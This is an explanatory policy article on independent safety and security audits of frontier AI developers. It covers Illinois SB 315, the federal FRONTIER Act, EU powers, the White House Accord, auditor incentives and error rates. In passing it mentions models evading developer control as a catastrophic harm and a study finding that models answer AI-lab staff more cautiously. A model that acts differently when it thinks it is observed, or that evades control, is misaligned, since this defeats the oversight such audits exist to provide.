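# What happens when an AI developer fails a safety or security audit

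## The audits, the firms and the rules now in place

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside body with no financial stake in the company examines how well the company keeps its models safe or guards them against theft, and then issues a signed report. An adverse finding is a written conclusion by the auditor that the developer has missed a requirement or that a safeguard is inadequate. Someone then has to decide the consequence, which could be a repair, a fine, a suspended model, a lost contract or nothing.

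Most of the rules that would determine what happens when a developer fails an audit do not yet apply. As of December 2026, no US developer has undergone a legally required frontier safety audit. Illinois has the only US statute that requires one, and the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028.

### Developers, models and frameworks

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models.

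AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. The heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

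The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the compute threshold but sorts companies by spending as well as income. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The federal bill would require a start-up with a frontier model to hire an auditor if it had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years, but Illinois would not. Illinois would require an auditor for a company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $900 million on AI over three years, while the federal bill would not.

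A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less compute might no longer be covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting as frontier any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition keeps up with the technology, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they were covered.

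Most audits start from the developer's safety framework, its published rules for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. The developer writes the framework, which sets out which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does before release if it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights and who inside the company is responsible. California's law, SB 53, relies on developers to write these rules themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, the state trusts them to design and disclose their own practices, and gives public bodies power to check the claims.

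These laws define "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that encourages one user after another to self-harm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine such harms too, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and information security.

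### Four kinds of examination

People use the word "audit" for at least four different exercises, and a developer can pass one while failing another.

In a compliance audit, auditors check whether the developer did what its own framework, or the law, requires. Illinois will require one every year. The auditors will report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls.

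An adequacy assessor judges whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the developer has promised in its framework. Suppose the developer promised to test for bioweapons assistance before each release, and runs a weak test each time. A compliance auditor would have little to report, but an adequacy assessor would have to ask whether the test would catch a dangerous model, and may well find that it would not. A company can also break its own rules without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a promised test on a trivial model.

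The FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, carry out adequacy assessments, and would require these only of very large developers. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Read literally, this would allow a more useful model to pose more risk. It also requires assessors to estimate quantities that nobody knows how to measure well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks are the key ones.

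A capability test examines the model rather than the company, to find out whether it can, for example, break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. Government bodies run some of these tests, chiefly the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as do non-profits such as METR. A high score becomes an adverse finding when the developer's framework or a law calls for safeguards at that level of capability and they are missing. The score is not an adverse finding in itself, because a model can be very capable at hacking and still be well contained.

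In the United States such government testing is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that two House members introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

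A security audit examines who can access the company's model weights, whether an intruder could copy them, and whether anyone would notice. Firms that test corporate computer systems already do similar work. Illinois and the federal bill both require the framework to cover weight security, which brings it into the compliance audit. The auditor then checks whether the company meets the level of protection it chose to promise.

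### Who audits, and how much they get to see

Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments currently rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give assessors more access, they do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The researchers propose a profession of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, with secure access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its compute, governance files and staff. Several of the researchers work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and so have some interest in a larger market for audits.

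The Illinois rules provide much of that access. Auditors are entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that worries legislators elsewhere. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said at a Washington panel on 1 December that his colleagues were considering how to prevent this conflict of interest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

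The more immediate problem may be finding qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the institutional independence the Act requires.

Audits also differ in how much confidence they can support. Brundage and colleagues propose rating this on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from 1 to 4. At the lowest level, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation.

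- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 brings more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a more rounded view of risk across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

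A clean result at AAL-1 gives a regulator fairly weak evidence, since the company supplied much of the material. An adverse finding at the same level can be quite strong evidence, because companies seldom invent proof of their own failings, but it may still be wrong. An auditor who sees only one component may fault a gap that another safeguard covers. The paper warns more generally against judging a whole company's risk from a single part of it.

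AI systems also change so often that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. Annual compliance audits, as in Illinois, are poorly suited to systems that change this often. The federal bill would require IVOs to report at least every six months and to file a supplement within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

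### The regimes as of December 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 7 July 2026. It shares most of its text with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires an audit. Those two laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but let each company decide how much outside scrutiny it gets.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-designated private bodies certify developers who volunteered, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from the same year, would have created a public register of AI auditors.

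President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Regime | Status and dates | Does it require an audit? | Does a bad result have a stated consequence? |
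|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law. Disclosure duties from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Yes: a yearly compliance audit for large frontier developers | Publication, and a copy to the state attorney general. Penalties attach to violations of the Act, not to the auditor's finding |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | No | No audit result to act on; the state can penalise violations |
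| California SB 813 | Bill from 2025; enactment unconfirmed | No: voluntary certification, as introduced | Loss of certification and of the legal protection that came with it, as introduced |
| California AB 1405 | Bill from 2025; enactment unconfirmed | No: it concerned the registration of auditors, as introduced | None for the developer, as introduced |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | No | No audit result to act on; the state can penalise violations |
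| EU AI Act | Law. Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; European Commission enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026 | No routine outside audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so | Yes: the Commission can require mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026; not law | Yes: a yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus ongoing adequacy assessment for very large ones | Partly: a developer must answer an IVO's recommended repairs, and the IVO must refer imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce |
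| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Promised, not required | None that a court could enforce |

Among the regimes already operating, only the EU's directly links an evaluation to a power over the model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand mitigation when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the Union. In Illinois, a developer will have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The attorney general will also get a copy and may sue over any violation it reveals. An auditor's unfavourable opinion will have no other automatic consequence.

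### The federal bill after the November elections

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two co-sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking record from September, lists no later action.

The bill as introduced could have eliminated the Illinois audit requirement before any audit took place. Its section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The sponsors' outline, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 315 among the statutes the clause targets. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text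 had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

By then, the November elections had given Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also cites a Politico story that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. These include audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors.

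A friendlier House is not enough to enact a law. H.R. 9925 lapses with the outgoing Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, 56 votes fall short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and neither chamber's majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts bipartisan openings but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. On the 1 December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a president to sign one in that time.

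Even if the bill passed quickly, developers would have at least a year to hire auditors. If it became law on 1 March 2027 with its original deadlines, large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire a compliance auditor, two months after the Illinois duty begins. For adequacy assessments, the Commerce Department would first have up to 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. If the department took the full 180 days and issued a licence on the last of them, that deadline would fall in late August 2028.

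## Deciding that a developer has failed

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) calls for an auditor's report with a description and recommendations, not a pass or fail result. An auditor could list two material deviations, praise the developer's internal controls and conclude that the company "substantially complied". Whether that company has failed depends on who reads the report and what action they can take.

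### From a finding to a failure

In Illinois, the most important reader of an audit report is the state attorney general. The Act requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a deviation from the framework can also be a violation over which the attorney general may sue. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could guide regulators by exposing gaps between written policies and actual practice, and that the findings could be used as evidence in litigation.

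However, the attorney general will start from a redacted copy of the report. Developers may black out whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, even in the copy the attorney general has a right to see. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department and the US Attorney General could ask for an unredacted adequacy assessment and the material behind it.

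That bill would require an IVO to report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" and recommend corrective actions. The developer would reply with what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO would sign an opinion on whether this is enough. The opinion is the closest the bill comes to a verdict, but a negative one would have little legal force. In its section on adequacy assessments, the U.S. House of Representatives text sets penalties for failings such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access, not replying to it, or misleading the Commerce Department. A developer that answered every recommendation on time, but with a plan the IVO judged inadequate, would have committed none of these failings. The department's regulations might address this, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that means action by the developer or by the IVO.

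The other way a finding can become a failure is through an emergency referral. If an IVO concludes that a model's shortcomings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the IVO approach, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

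The bill's definition of "imminent" is also ambiguous. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this makes any foreseeable risk that exists today imminent, because it is already present. An IVO that took this reading would refer almost every serious deficiency to the Secretary, while one that used the word in its everyday sense might never refer anything. The sponsors could clarify the definition in the rewritten bill.

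### Keeping promises and being safe enough

The Illinois and federal compliance audits are described in nearly the same words but differ in scope. Illinois auditors will check compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to follow its framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, because that duty is in section 15. The federal compliance auditor would check only whether the developer followed its framework. A company that misled the public about a model's dangers could therefore do well in the federal audit but badly in the Illinois one.

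Neither text defines "substantially complied" or "material deviations". Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The first auditors will have to decide for themselves what the terms mean. A sensible rule would be to call a deviation material if it could have changed a decision to release a model or use it internally, or if it left the weights exposed. Under this rule, a safety test that ran two days late would matter little unless the results arrived after release.

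The developer also has some control over the standard it is judged against. A company that finds a promise inconvenient can weaken it, publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days, and comply with the weaker version from then on. The federal bill would limit this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Illinois lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't set a minimum level of protection for each.

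An IVO would instead have to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could pass the compliance audit and fail this test, as the following example with invented figures shows.

Suppose that a developer's framework promises to protect unreleased weights against criminal hackers, and that the developer does everything it promised. Its newest model, however, is so good at cyberattacks that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal it. The compliance auditor reports substantial compliance and no material deviations, but the IVO has to consider the risk of theft by the intelligence service. It estimates a 1% chance that someone steals the model and uses it in an attack that does $500 billion of damage, an expected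 loss of $5 billion. The same security would be unacceptable if the model's anticipated benefits were worth $3 billion but acceptable if they were worth $8 billion.

The verdict is also sensitive to the IVO's assumptions. An IVO that put the chance of theft and attack at 2% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and fail the developer in both cases. The bill does not specify the period over which to count benefits or how to weigh revenue against deaths, so two competent IVOs could reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

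Another problem is that the test compares total benefits with total risk. In the $8 billion case, suppose a $100 million security upgrade would remove $4 billion of the expected loss. The developer should buy it, but its mitigation is acceptable under the definition even without the upgrade, because the benefits already exceed the risk. It would be better for the IVO to check whether any available safeguard costs less than the harm it would prevent. The IVO would then catch the missing upgrade without having to estimate the value of the whole model.

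### The accountant's four grades

Financial auditors also have to summarise many findings for outsiders, and they do so by issuing one of four kinds of opinion. The choice depends on whether a problem is material, meaning large enough to affect a reader's decisions, and whether it is pervasive, meaning that it affects the accounts as a whole. AI auditors could adopt this scale fairly easily, though neither Illinois nor the federal bill requires it.

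| Opinion | When accountants give it | A possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The developer ran the tests it promised and protected the weights as it promised |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a material problem, or a material lack of evidence, in a limited area | One model went out before its test results arrived, but the other releases followed the framework |
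| Adverse | Material problems are so widespread that the accounts as a whole mislead | Managers routinely override the framework |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion, and the gap could be both material and pervasive | The developer will not let the auditor see how it decides on releases or who can reach the weights |

An adverse opinion is a judgement on the whole audit, whereas an adverse finding concerns a single requirement or safeguard, so a report could contain several adverse findings and still end in a qualified opinion. The Illinois wording fits the two kinds of opinion quite well. A conclusion that the developer "substantially complied" with some material deviations corresponds to a qualified opinion, and a conclusion that it did not substantially comply corresponds to an adverse one.

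The scale also has the same limit here as in accounting. A company close to bankruptcy can receive a clean opinion if its accounts report its position accurately, and a developer with weak safeguards can receive a clean compliance opinion. The adequacy of the safeguards needs a separate grade, and anyone relying on a "clean audit" should check whether the result is for compliance or adequacy.

### When the developer refuses access

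The disclaimer is the grade most likely to cause trouble, because a developer can cause it by withholding evidence. In company accounting, withholding evidence rarely helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept annual accounts with a disclaimer, so a listed company that obstructs its auditor ends up in much the same position as one that never had an audit.

AI regulators would need a similar rule. Suppose an undisclosed deficiency would cost a developer $50 million in penalties and lost contracts if the auditor found it, while refusing access would cost $5 million. Any developer in that position will refuse. To prevent this, refusing has to cost at least as much as the worst finding it could plausibly hide.

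Refusal doesn't prove a deficiency, however. The documents might contain a customer's secrets or classified work, or the auditor might have asked for more than the audit needed. The fairest approach would be to record a disclaimer, withhold anything that depends on a clean report, and penalise the refusal itself. The regulator would not assume that the developer has the fault the auditor was looking for. Auditors should also distinguish refusal from cases where nobody yet knows how to check a requirement, as with much of what the higher AI Assurance Levels would require. Those cases should not count against the developer.

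The federal bill partly addresses this. An IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, and refusing access is a violation that carries a penalty. Any security rules the developer imposes on the IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In Illinois, the argument is less direct. Section 10 includes the right of access, and the audit covers compliance with section 10, so an auditor who is refused access can report the refusal as a material deviation. UK AISI tests models by agreement, so a developer can withhold one.

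The Illinois right, however, covers only "materials", while the federal bill also lists personnel and systems. A developer in Illinois might hand over every document but refuse to let its engineers speak to the auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. A regulator should therefore treat handing over many documents but allowing no interviews as a partial refusal.

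### How often a failing result is wrong

Even an honest auditor with full access will make mistakes, and how often that happens should affect how harshly anyone acts on the result. The example below uses invented figures because no legally required frontier audit has yet taken place that could provide real ones.

Suppose auditors assess 100 developers, 20 of which have serious deficiencies. They catch 80% of the deficient developers and wrongly fail 10% of the sound ones.

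| | Deficient developers | Sound developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor fails them | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Auditor passes them | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

When most developers are sound, even auditors who rarely fail a sound developer can produce many mistaken failures. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are deficient, and auditors fail 80% of the deficient ones and 10% of the sound ones. They would correctly fail 16 developers and wrongly fail 8, so one in three failures would be a mistake. This share rises when deficiencies are rarer. If only 5 of the 100 developers were deficient, the same auditors would correctly fail 4 and wrongly fail 9 or 10, so most failures would be mistakes.

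If a second auditor with the same error rates independently examines the 24 developers that failed, it will on average fail 12.8 of the 16 deficient developers and 0.8 of the 8 sound ones. About 94% of the developers that fail twice are deficient, up from 67% after the first audit.

Acting only on double failures gives a regulator more certainty, but it lets more deficient developers escape. The second auditor clears 3.2 of the deficient developers, on top of the 4 that the first auditor missed, so more than a third escape. About 31% of the developers cleared by the second audit are deficient, compared with 5% of those that passed the first. A regulator should therefore keep watching a developer that failed once and then passed.

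The improvement also depends on the auditors making different mistakes. If half of the false alarms came from a faulty test that both auditors use, the second auditor would repeat those 4 of the 8 mistakes and, on average, 0.4 of the other 4. Only about 74% of the double failures would then be correct. Two auditors who approach a model in the same way could also both miss the same dangerous behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August 2026 that frontier models respond differently depending on who they are told they are talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously.

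The bill would let the Commerce Department order something like a second audit, an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The department could use the same IVO, however, which would be likely to repeat its own errors. Illinois has no equivalent, so a developer that disputed a finding would have to do so in public or in court. As a cheaper safeguard, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an audit without letting them influence its conclusions. This would catch some false alarms before publication.

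### Matching the severity to the certainty

These error rates give a rough rule for how severe a consequence can be. After the first audit, there are two correct failures for every wrong one. Imposing a consequence on all 24 developers that failed is therefore worthwhile only if the average harm it does to a sound developer is less than twice the average harm it prevents at a deficient one. After the second audit, the ratio of correct to wrong failures is sixteen to one, so the harm to a sound developer need only be less than sixteen times the harm prevented.

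A regulator can reasonably respond to a single adverse finding with closer monitoring, a repeat of the disputed test or a deadline for explaining the result. If the finding is wrong, these measures would take some of the developer's staff time and perhaps embarrass it. Withdrawing a widely used model would disrupt every business that relies on it, and some customers might never return. In most cases the regulator should wait until the finding is confirmed before taking a step like this.

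Waiting is risky when the possible harm is very large. A regulator who is only 10% sure of a deficiency should still restrict a model for two weeks if the harm this would prevent if the deficiency is real is more than nine times the harm it would cause if it is not. This is a good reason for the bill to require an IVO to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary without seeking a second opinion. It is also a reason to keep the first restriction short and easy to reverse while a second auditor checks the finding.

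For this to work, auditors would have to report separately how serious the problem would be if the finding were correct and how confident they are that it is correct, because a single grade cannot show both. A developer should not be suspended for filing its paperwork late, however strong the evidence, but even a tentative finding that an intruder has copied the weights should get a response before next year's audit.

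### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The error rates in the example assume that auditors try to be accurate. But the federal bill follows Illinois in letting developers choose and pay their auditors. For compliance audits, it also copies the Illinois bans on financial ties and result-based fees.

The ban on result-based pay is useful, but it leaves in place the strongest incentive, which is the auditor's wish to be rehired. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. The developer must pay this year's $3 million whatever the auditor concludes, but it can hire somebody else next year, so a harsh report puts the other $27 million at risk. Neither text stops a developer from changing auditors after a bad result.

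The section on adequacy assessments by IVOs does not include the ban on result-based pay. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could add a ban there. Leaving that to the department's discretion would be odd, because an IVO's opinion requires more judgement than a compliance audit and so gives the IVO more room to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and standard terms of engagement that would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Illinois requires each report to list the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit, which covers part of the proposed disclosure,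 but it doesn't impose a waiting period.

Auditors can face social as well as financial pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo similarly said that auditors who have desks in the building and go for drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise their new friends. This is in tension with his own advice that auditors need access to people. Rotating the audit team's members would ease the problem, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

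Alternatively, the government could conduct the reviews itself. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would have the National Security Agency review models before release, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Government reviewers would not depend on developers for fees, but they would answer to an administration with its own reasons to want particular models released or delayed, and they would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts.

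### Licences and lawsuits

The bill guards against auditors who are too friendly to developers mainly by threatening their licences. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence from the industry, or if it departed from its approved plan badly enough to impair its work. The department would also have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

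Fathom believes that competing verifiers, accountable in this way for real-world outcomes, will keep improving their methods, while a fixed legal standard would fall behind. That may be right, but the defence also rewards unhelpful caution. An IVO that reports every conceivable weakness is safe whatever happens later. If overcautious IVOs caught 90% of deficient developers in the earlier example but wrongly failed 25% of sound ones, they would fail 38 developers, only 18 of them correctly. A regulator would learn less from each of these failures than from one reported by the less cautious auditors.

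The department also might not use the power often. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could work for years before an incident exposed it. And if only two or three firms held licences, revoking one would leave its clients without an assessor and give the remaining firms more work than they could handle. Accounting has had this difficulty since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal left four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. A fine or a temporary ban on new clients would be easier to use than revocation, and the department should provide for both in its regulations. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence.

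Lawsuits would do little more to discipline IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophic risk materialising in a model it assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. If a cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO, however careless its assessment had been.

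There is a reasonable case for some legal protection, because a small audit firm could not survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster and few insurers would cover one. Without immunity, there might be no IVOs to hire. But the bill grants immunity to any IVO that held a licence at the time of the assessment, regardless of the quality of its work. Brundage and colleagues also favour legal protection for auditors, but only if they follow established best practices. Adding that condition to the bill would preserve IVOs' incentive to be careful.

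The immunity also covers only losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises, so it protects an IVO that wrongly passed a dangerous developer. On the bill's wording, a safe developer that was wrongly failed could still try to sue the IVO over its lost business. The IVO could ask for a waiver in its contract, but it would be negotiating with the company it was about to assess. The threat of revocation gives an IVO a reason to be strict, while the hope of repeat business and the fear of a client's lawsuit give it reasons to be lenient. It's hard to predict which incentives would be stronger, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

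### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Good experimental evidence exists on what happens when audited companies choose and pay their auditors, though it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator.

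The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old rules. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

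Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers' measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were making up numbers to suit their clients. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

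The Gujarat result is a strong reason not to rely on professional ethics alone. Frontier developers might behave better than Gujarati factories, and their auditors will have reputations to protect, but the incentive is the same. The result also suggests that a ban on result-based pay is too weak a remedy. The researchers changed who chose the auditor, where the money came from and whether anybody checked the work. They made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

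Some of the package would be harder to use in AI. Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and a large supply of auditors. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If there were five developers and three IVOs, each IVO would expect to audit the same developers again soon. An auditor with one or two clients also depends far more on each than an auditor with fifty, which makes the original problem worse.

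Central payment would be easier. A government could choose the auditor and pay it with a fee charged to developers, even if there were only five of them. The federal bill already requires large developers to pay fees to cover the cost of a public register, so the department would have a way to collect the money. Congress would have to stop developers from hiring their own auditors, which the current bill does not do.

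Checking auditors by repeating their work would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. No instrument measures whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so when two IVOs disagree there may be no way to tell which one is right. If six developers each received two assessments a year, repeating one in five would also produce only two or three comparisons a year, and it would take a very long time to distinguish a good IVO from a poor one.

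A regulator could avoid part of this problem by checking individual facts instead of overall verdicts, as the engineers in Gujarat did. Each audit report will contain many facts that someone else can check, such as the date of a safety test, the model version it covered, or the number of employees who could copy the weights on a given day. A second team could recheck fifty of these from every report at modest cost. The rechecks would quickly expose an IVO that accepted whatever the developer told it, though they would not establish whether an IVO's judgement was sound.

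## Consequences that rest on a company's own promise

The United States has no audit requirement in force yet, so the reviews under way in late 2026 rest on voluntary agreements by the companies. These agreements specify, in varying detail, what outsiders may examine and publish, but they leave the response to a bad result almost entirely to the company.

### The White House Accord

The Accord that the six companies signed in September is one page long. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text, each company promises four layers of control:

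- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
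- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to ensure that the company remedies any issues they identify.

The phrase "operating as intended" makes the external review closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment. If a company chose to monitor only one in ten of the AI agents it runs internally, and did so faultlessly, the auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended, even though the other 90% are not monitored.

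The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves sending the report to the government or the public. The only consequence of an adverse finding is the committee's duty to see that the company fixes the problem. The Accord sets no deadline for the repair and no limit on using the model in the meantime. It also has no procedure for cases where the committee rejects the finding or does nothing.

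The committee's independence offers limited reassurance. Independent directors usually don't work in the company's management, but they still owe duties to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' returns, but the Accord gives the public no way to check whether they have.

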